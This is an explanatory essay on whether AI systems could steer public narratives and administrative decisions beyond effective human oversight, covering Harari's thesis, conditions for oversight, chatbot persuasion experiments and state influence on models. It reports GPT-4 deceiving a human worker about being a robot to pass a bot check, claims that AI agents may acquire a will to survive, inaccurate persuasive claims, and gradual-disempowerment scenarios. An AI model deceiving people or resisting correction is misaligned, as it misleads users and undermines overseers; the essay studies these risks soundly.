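# Whether AI systems could control narratives and bureaucratic decisions without effective human oversight

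## What is claimed, and what effective oversight means

AI systems now write text that people read as news, advice or argument, and public bodies use them to sort, score and sometimes decide cases. Historians, computer scientists and political theorists disagree about where this leads. The worry is that AI systems could shape what a population believes and control its government's administrative decisions, while the ministers, officials and voters nominally in charge lose the ability to check or correct the systems.

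The worry concerns both narratives and bureaucratic decisions. Narratives are accounts of events that many people share and act on, such as who is to blame for a crisis or why a government is legitimate. Bureaucratic decisions are the rulings that public offices make about particular people, such as on a benefit, a visa or a tax bill. Language connects the two, and Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, has argued for that connection most forcefully.

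### Harari's argument

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema Magazine interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari calls the ability to cooperate in very large numbers the human "superpower" and credits it mainly to shared stories. He points out that a brilliant physicist cannot build an atom bomb alone. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, millions of people in all, and an ideology or a religion binds them to the project. The story need not be true to unite people. For example, nobody knows what Jesus looked like, yet churches and homes have displayed much the same face for two thousand years.

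The daily running of a state depends not only on stories but also on laws, ledgers, court files and licences, which also consist of words. Harari gives the example of the best tax lawyer in the United States, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but, within the legal system, more powerful than all the lions in the world, because he or she knows how to use that system. Harari argues that AI systems likewise need no robot army, because banks, armies and media companies install them where words already have force. He therefore says people should worry about "AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators". The description of his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, reproduced in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, also calls AIs "native bureaucrats" and lists the decisions they could take over: bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes.

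He had already argued in The Economist, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, that software able to generate language had broken into the code on which civilisation runs. He put it most bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, where he said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI" and named law, books and religion, according to Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

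That sentence claims more than the argument supports. Skill with words does not by itself give anyone power over a tenant's benefit. A judgment binds because bailiffs, banks and police act on it, and a clerk's letter counts because a statute gives the clerk's office authority. An AI system takes over part of the legal system only if institutions give its output authority. Harari's reply to a question at Davos partly fills this gap. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, suggested that people would go on valuing human authors, just as they still watch human sprinters although machines are faster. Harari answered by asking which of two financial advisers people would follow, a human with a sympathetic life story or an AI with better advice. His reply gives a reason why people would hand over authority, which the claim needs far more than a theory of words.

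### The technology in brief

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a statistical model that estimates the probability of long sequences of words. Given a letter's opening words, "After reviewing your claim, we have decided to", the model assigns a probability to "grant", "refuse" and every other possible next word, picks one, and repeats the process until the letter is complete. The basic procedure does not check whether a refusal is legally correct.

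After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further. This stage, called post-training, sets how the model behaves and which answers it favours. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer; Farrell and colleagues put the number of such raters in the tens of thousands. A system prompt is applied later and takes fewer resources. It consists of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's conversation begins. A city that runs a benefits chatbot might instruct it to discuss only housing and never to predict the outcome of a claim. Whoever controls post-training or the system prompt can change many conversations at once.

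An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, while a chatbot only answers questions. Typically, a program treats a language model's output as commands. If the output is a command to open a file, the program opens it and returns the contents to the model, whose next output depends on them. An agent in a benefits office could read a claim, look up the applicant's wages, draft a refusal and send it. Harari uses "agent" in a stronger sense, to mean something that learns, changes and decides by itself, and much of the disagreement about his thesis comes from switching between the two senses.

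Many of the systems that public offices use are simpler than this. Some produce only a risk score, a number that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of something, such as fraud. But all statistical models of this family share a weakness that matters for oversight. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain that models trained to perform well on average do worse in rare situations, and may give no signal when they have entered one. Applicants with unusual lives are therefore most exposed to errors that nobody flags.

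### Three claims under one name

Harari's warnings combine three claims, which can be called capture, drift and independent aims. They are better considered separately because each would require different evidence and different remedies.

Capture means that a few people use AI to steer the public and the state. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), an essay in The Atlantic, appeared under a heading warning that AI "will further concentrate power among a small elite" unless someone acts to stop it. At Davos, Harari said that AI systems entering a country would probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. On this account AI is an instrument, much as a censor's office or a party newspaper once was, though Harari also thinks it could make centralised dictatorship work better than it did in the twentieth century.

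How serious capture is depends on whether the owners of AI models change their models' answers about politics, and whether those answers shift opinions by enough percentage points to matter. It also depends on whether a ruler can replace officials who might refuse an order with automated surveillance and administration. Rival models with different owners would make capture less serious, as would users who notice the slant and stop using the model.

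Drift can happen without anyone intending it. Each ministry, bank and court hands over one more task because the system is cheaper or faster, and after enough of these steps nobody can take the tasks back. Harari cites social media as a precedent. The companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the platforms, and the algorithms promoted outrage because it held attention. In his telling, no executive had ordered this. He also blames these algorithms for the danger American democracy is in, a much larger causal claim that no measurement in the interview supports. His doubt about the off switch is easier to defend. An operator can shut down one faulty model, but no government can shut down thousands of models once its hospitals, schools and armies depend on them.

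Academics call a broad form of drift gradual disempowerment, which is also the title of an influential paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that these scenarios replace the sudden seizure of control in older accounts of AI catastrophe with a slow erosion of economic and political systems, which makes collapse more likely. The paper also offers what its subtitle calls a mechanism-based critique of two of the gradual scenarios. Asking for a mechanism is fair, because states have absorbed typewriters, mainframes and outsourcing without losing control of themselves. Anyone who fears drift therefore has to show at which step correction stops working, and why the people affected would not notice in time. The American historian Jill Lepore treats the matter as something people are doing, knowingly or not. According to the announcement of her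 Tanner Lectures at Yale University (2026), she examines what humans intend in giving up constitutional democracy for "government by machine".

Ordinary administrative data could settle much of the argument over drift, without any theory of what goes on inside an AI system. The relevant questions are how often officials depart from a machine's recommendation, whether they do so when the recommendation is wrong, whether the office could still do the work by hand, and how many people who receive a wrong decision get it reversed.

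The claim that AI systems pursue ends nobody gave them needs a different kind of evidence. Harari told the Davos audience that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". He compared leaders who rely on AI to Vortigern, the British king who, in a story Harari calls part myth, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost the country to them. Harari also argued that an AI system with legal personhood could soon run a bank account, a lawsuit or a company with no human behind it. Some countries already treat corporations, rivers or gods as legal persons, but human executives or trustees always make the decisions for them.

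Good evidence that an AI system has an aim of its own would be that it persistently conceals what it does, resists correction or pursues the same unassigned goal across many tasks and under varied instructions. A single episode is not enough. In the review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson retells one of the book's cases, in which testers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of getting past an online puzzle that screens out bots. GPT-4 got help from a human worker and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have poor eyesight. The falsehood matters, and a system that finds means its makers did not foresee is worrying for anyone who has to supervise it. But the testers set the goal, so the case does not show that GPT-4 had an aim of its own.

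### Whether the claim gives AI too much agency

Harari's critics mostly object to the word "agent". In its review of *Nexus* (2025), Barcelona City Council says he "assigns AI an agency and intent that it does not actually possess", since a system does nothing unless humans set it a goal. Farrell and colleagues argue more fully that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. Large models, they say, summarise and recombine what people have already written, and making them bigger will not change that. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing indirectly on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues trace the illusion of a mind to people's old habit of talking about markets and states as if they were persons. Farrell and Shalizi now call it "a category error" to see large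 models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The objection has real force against the idea of AI with independent aims, though somewhat less than it had in March 2025, because developers have since done much more to turn large models into agents that act over many steps and respond to the results. Farrell and colleagues accept that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from acquiring the missing capacities. Harari's wording has varied. In *Nexus*, as Robinson notes, he grants that the word "goal" is problematic for a system that has no desires, yet at Davos in 2026 he spoke of a will to survive. People still dispute whether behaviour that looks purposeful is a reason for fear if there is no mind behind it.

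The objection does not weaken the concern about capture, because whoever controls an AI system can use it for their own aims even if it has none. The Barcelona review concedes that misuse remains a risk. Farrell and colleagues worry about concentrated ownership of the models for much the same reason.

If anything, AI's lack of intentions strengthens the case for drift. Farrell and Shalizi observe that bureaucracies and markets have no intentions either, yet look monstrous to people who suffer under the power they create. In the 2025 article's example, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up, though nobody wanted that outcome. Gardels, who conducted the Noema interview, starts from Harari's position and reaches a similar conclusion in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The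 Terminator*. He compares the AI bureaucrat to Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who in her view carried out policy without reflecting on it, and concludes that thoughtless agents can do great harm. The comparison is heavy-handed, but it does separate harm from intention. For both capture and drift, then, the question is whether people can still see what the systems do and correct it.

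### What effective oversight requires

Institutions often respond to concerns about AI oversight by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The promise means that someone will be present, but oversight is effective only if that person has information about what the system does, understands it well enough to spot errors, has the time and authority to change results, and actually corrects the wrong ones.

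These conditions are close to a philosophical definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which says that people oversee effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) explains the terms. Causal power is the ability to change the output by intervening. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the effects of an intervention, so it covers both information and understanding. Self-control means that overseers direct their own actions, which a threat from another person can prevent. Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly, which bad working conditions weaken. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds the design of the overseer's work to the list and argues that a motivating job makes the right intentions more likely.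 Actual correction is a separate condition here because corrections can be counted, while intentions are hard to observe.

In an invented but ordinary case, a tenant applies for housing benefit after her employer has paid her three months of back wages in one month. The city's software compares her stated income with payroll records, treats that month as typical, finds her above the limit and recommends refusal. An official opens the file and signs the refusal after thirty seconds.

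If the screen shows only "income above limit", the official lacks the information to find the mistake. If it also shows the payroll entries, she still has to know that the software multiplies the latest month by twelve, or she will read the large figure as a high salary. She also needs time to check the figure against the wage slips, which might take ten minutes. If she needs a supervisor's consent to depart from any recommendation, she has less authority than her signature suggests. Even with the necessary information, knowledge, time and authority, she may still sign because it is late and her manager counts how many files she completes. If any of these safeguards fails, the tenant loses her benefit. The refusal is then an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a machine makes, or in practice settles, even if an official signs it.

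An official who spends thirty seconds on a file may still be exercising effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that different settings demand different levels of knowledge and power. Thirty seconds is enough for an application from someone who plainly lives in another city. The city could test its oversight by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the officials correct. Checking every file properly, at ten minutes each instead of thirty seconds, would reduce the number an official clears from 120 an hour to six, so the city would need twenty times the staff. A city that bought the software to save money would have a strong reason to keep the shorter reviews, and this is how drift would occur in a benefits office.

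In a dispute Harari describes over Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, both sides also agree that humans were involved but disagree about how much oversight they exercised. One side told him that people approved the AI's choices with very little review, because they lacked the time or perhaps the willingness. The other insisted that human analysts checked all the relevant data before any strike. Harari was not sure which account to believe and suspected that practice varied over the course of the war.

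Narratives are harder to oversee, because it is less clear who the overseer is. It might be staff at the company that built the model, a regulator, or readers themselves. Each would need to see what the system tells other people, but chatbot conversations are normally private. Readers of a newspaper can see the account of a crisis it gives to everyone and dispute it, while a chatbot user sees only one conversation and cannot tell whether many other users received the same slant.

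## How conversation with AI changes opinions

Whether a slant in private chatbot conversations matters depends on how much a conversation can change someone's opinion and how long the change lasts. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people. Much of the best evidence comes from a group around Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The evidence is strong on how a conversation affects paid volunteers in the minutes after it ends, but much weaker on how such conversations affect an electorate.

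### How researchers measure persuasion

A participant reads a policy statement, such as "the state should build more council housing", and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. She then exchanges messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and rates her agreement again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with an AI about something unpolitical. If final agreement averages 60 among participants who had the persuasive conversation and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Without the control group, researchers could not separate the chatbot's influence from the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice.

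An effect of 10 pp is an average, so everyone may have moved ten points, or a fifth of the group may have moved fifty while the rest stayed put. A participant who goes from 20 to 30 adds to the effect but still opposes the policy, so a 10 pp effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest test of this kind involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which changes to a model or its instructions most increase its persuasive effect. They first confirmed that a conversation persuades people more than a written message does. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers' opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved opinions 3.6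 points more than the message did.

They then varied the model's size, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. For each change, the table shows the starting effect and the gain.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Starting effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Ten times more computation in the initial training (projection) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
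| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method, models their developers had already refined | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |

Personal data made the least difference. None of the three methods of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than 1 percentage point to persuasion, although many people fear that an AI system will study each voter and find the argument that works only on that person. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than 3.2 percentage points, the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

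To choose the chatbot's replies, the researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, the second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The result suggests that a few big companies may not be able to restrict access to persuasive AI.

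Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting (changing the instructions given to the model) by up to 27%. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains are smaller. The 27% is an increase from 8.3 pp, when the model was told only to "Be as persuasive as you can", to 10.6 pp, when it was told to supply facts and evidence. More psychological strategies did worse. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the bare instruction, and so was deep canvassing, in which human campaigners listen patiently and share personal stories.

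The quantity of information made the conversations persuasive. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. But more persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

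Persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. In one condition, researchers explicitly told a model to invent information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones. This is a little reassuring about motive, since persuading people does not require lying, but users are still exposed to the false claims.

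### AI against human persuaders

An effect of 10 percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how much a skilled person could persuade someone in the same fifteen minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people in real time with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The study included 18,978 conversations. The first three of its four experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the AI models argued with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best before.

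Ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than that. To find more persuasive humans, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 laypeople and kept roughly the best tenth, whose effect was still 5.6 points smaller than the AI's. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps or in the street, had an effect 5.9 points smaller than the AI's. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

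The AI models' advantage appears to come from writing faster and at greater length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, then compared these constrained models with 43 of the debaters, who had by then spent another eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. The difference between the two groups was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. This suggests that the models argue about as well as very good debaters when held to the same speed and length.

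Speed probably matters because it lets persuaders make more claims. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while constrained ones made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

This does not prove that the number of claims matters, because the researchers controlled speed and length and then counted claims, rather than varying only the number of claims. People who talked to a constrained model also enjoyed it less and felt less understood. No one knows why claims persuade, either. Each additional claim may add to the effect, more claims may raise the chance that one is convincing, or a long list may impress people who don't evaluate any of it.

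The rules of the contest also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in ready-made paragraphs would have narrowed the gap. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that the canvassers lacked, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust.

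People were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In a private conversation, only the user can object to a false claim, and the people studied mostly could not tell when they should. If users are to act as the check on what AI systems say, they will need help from outside the conversation.

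### What is left after some months

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift from conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the contest between AI and human persuaders rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

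It is remarkable that a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot still had any effect ten months later, and this suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect was small, and the estimate is imprecise, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up, as they had the main experiments.

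If 5% of voters each had one such conversation and the 1.9 pp shift lasted, the average opinion across all voters would move by roughly 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 pp, which is too small for polls to detect. The result changes a good deal with reach, repetition and timing, as the next table shows.

| Share of voters reached | One conversation, months later (pp) | Four conversations, months later, if effects add up (pp) | One conversation, just finished (pp) |
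|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The column for four conversations rests on a guess, because none of these experiments tested whether a second and third conversation add to the effect of the first, only refresh it, or bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future work, and it may be the most important one. The table also assumes that voters who would never sign up for a paid survey respond like those who do, and that nobody argues the other side. Two parties with equally good chatbots and equal reach could cancel each other out. Finally, the numbers measure agreement with a policy, and many people who agree with a party on housing still vote against it.

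Because the effect decays over ten months, anyone who wants a lasting change in what a population believes has to keep persuading people. The decay offers less protection in the last week of an election campaign, when the effect only has to last until polling day.

The experiments also measured agreement with a single policy, which is narrower than a narrative. Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have used AI to talk people into and out of conspiracy beliefs, and a conspiracy theory is closer to a narrative. But a narrative also has to spread, and none of the experiments described here tracked whether people passed on what the chatbot had told them.

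### From opinions to actions

The researchers ran a fourth experiment in the same contest to test whether a conversation could lead people to give away money, not just change a survey answer. The charity was Save the Children, for which the canvassing firm had raised funds over a period of seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a conversation. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI model, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either. The sum was also small, and participants had only just received it.

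In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on the petition website and agreed to hear from the organisation behind it. A conversation with an AI model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

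Presenting facts was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix every technique. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. I would be cautious about the lack of correlation, because one would be hard to detect among eight strategies with fairly similar effects on signing.

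Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A campaign could therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to persuade its opponents, and a 0 to 100 scale of agreement would show little of this effect.

### Getting people into the conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk with an AI, but a campaign has to find its own audience. For this reason, political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the cost of both steps.

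Two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, compared chatbots with videos that argued for the same policies. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbots had no clear advantage over the videos in either experiment. However, they were older models with instructions based largely on canvassing, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The models that beat the debaters a year later wrote about 300 words in each reply.

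To find out what a conversation costs, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If conversations persuade 5 people in 100, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Recruiting through a paid survey platform lowered the figure to $48. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for an ordinary video advertisement.

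The comparison depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a video advertisement keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect in real life, where people look away, but that a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess among the twelve experts they consulted; the median was 14%. With the median, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, it would cost more than $500 per persuaded voter on Meta. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and their estimate is best read as showing how little anyone knows about chatbots' effects outside the laboratory.

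Getting many people to chat is a separate obstacle. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI models were less than three times as persuasive as untrained laypeople, so a layperson's message with ten times the audience would still have shifted opinion more in total.

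Using AI may also harm a campaign's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. People rated the outreach as less acceptable, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, when an AI chatbot would do the talking. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and felt somewhat more pressure on their freedom to decide, but they were no less willing to take part.

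Voters who disapprove of campaign chatbots may still be persuaded by them. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and it persuaded both groups equally. A campaign that expects voters to resent its chatbot but still be persuaded has a reason to hide that it uses one rather than stop using it.

The strongest reply to Tappin is that people now start these conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and that social media users ask chatbots to settle points in public arguments. Reaching these people doesn't require advertisements or a doorstep campaign that they might resent. On this view, exposure is no longer a problem, at least for the companies that run the chatbots and decide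 what their models will argue.

A weaker form of Tappin's argument still holds. The large effects come from fourteen-minute debates with a model instructed to change the person's mind, whereas in everyday use someone might ask a chatbot what a new tax means for her rent. A slight slant in an ordinary answer would presumably have less effect each time, but millions of people may ask such questions repeatedly. None of the experiments above followed people through months of everyday use of a chatbot with a consistent slant.

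## Who decides what AI systems tell the public

Everyday chatbot answers can become slanted at five points: the text a model learns from, its post-training, the system prompt, any web search it runs, and a filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. Different people control these points, and some slants arise without anyone choosing them.

*DeepSeek for healthcare*, a 2026 paper on medical uses of a Chinese model, reports that researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning incidents in Shaanxi province, where parents had protested. DeepSeek supported the suppression of the protests and justified limits on press coverage "to prevent the spread of false information that may cause unnecessary social panic". The answer alone does not show why. DeepSeek may have repeated the position of Chinese newspapers, its developer may have trained it to defend the state, or it may have been following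 a standing instruction to do so.

### The text a model learns from

Developers copy much of their training text from web pages in bulk. They choose what to keep, but governments and publishers influence what is available to copy. A state that controls its press can therefore affect foreign models without approaching an AI company.

The fullest evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026). They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for wording that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%, so training text about Chinese politics contains far more state wording than training text about nonpolitical subjects.

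The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama-2-13b extra training on state-coordinated articles. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the numbers set in training so that anyone can run and modify a copy. After training on as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained copy gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when both answered in Chinese. The figure would be about 50% if the articles had no effect. It measures how often the retrained copy's answer was more pro-government, but not by how much. Articles concentrated at the end of training probably have more effect than the same articles scattered among billions of pages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such articles can change a model's answers than of how much they change the answers of commercial models.

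Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the national language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The cross-country result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways.

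Developers can limit the influence of state propaganda on a model by choosing its training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that removes Russian state propaganda from training data, which its developers believe nobody had done before. They cite as an example Russia's 2023 restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", which in effect make it a crime to disagree publicly with the state on gay rights. Russian web pages on the subject therefore mostly carry one view. Whoever builds such a filter also decides what counts as propaganda, though in this case outsiders can read the developers' reasoning and dispute it.

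### Post-training and refusals

Post-training gives a developer more direct control and can be cheap. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, most of which came out left of centre. He then showed that training a model further on a modest amount of politically aligned text could move it to a chosen place on the political spectrum, which did not need the resources of a large company. However, questionnaire answers are only a rough guide to what a model tells people in conversation.

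Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. According to the regulator, 238 services completed the filing process in 2024.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

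When DeepSeek did answer, about 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. False answers like this are worse than refusals, because a reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

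Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap. It was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that Chinese models didn't refuse more questions just because they were technically weaker. Switching to English did not remove most of the gap, which suggests that Chinese-language training text alone didn't cause it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins could also explain its openness. They caution that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

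In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating a political rule by changing one detail of a request and keeping the rest the same. Of the ten models they tested, the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in a foreign or fictional country. General caution cannot explain that difference. The models also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for criticism, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

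This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. The models applied this distinction less precisely and also refused some requests for criticism that could not have helped anyone organise. Chatbots draft leaflets and translate appeals as well as answer questions, so their refusals can withhold practical help that newspaper censors never provided.

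### One instruction for every conversation

A change to a chatbot's system prompt takes effect immediately. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

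The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's prompt was changed in the early hours of 14 May and that xAI issued a statement on 16 May. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. In February, after Grok briefly censored some sources, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible or exactly what had changed.

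If xAI's account is right, an employee acted against the owner's wishes, which is a different problem from an owner using a chatbot for propaganda. Outsiders cannot check xAI's account. In either case, one person with access could change overnight what Grok told people across a large social network.

People noticed because Grok kept returning to the subject. An instruction to describe one party's budget slightly more favorably would have been much harder to spot. Publishing the prompt makes such an instruction riskier to add, provided the published prompt is the one in use.

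### What a web search adds

When a chatbot searches the web, it adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. Someone with no access to the company can then influence the answer by publishing a page that the search finds.

In September 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* reported a test by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. The group asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after retrieving pages that mentioned the sanctions. The test shows that these chatbots do not enforce the sanctions. Because the requests named the outlets, it does not measure how often Russian propaganda reaches someone who asks a neutral question about the war in Ukraine.

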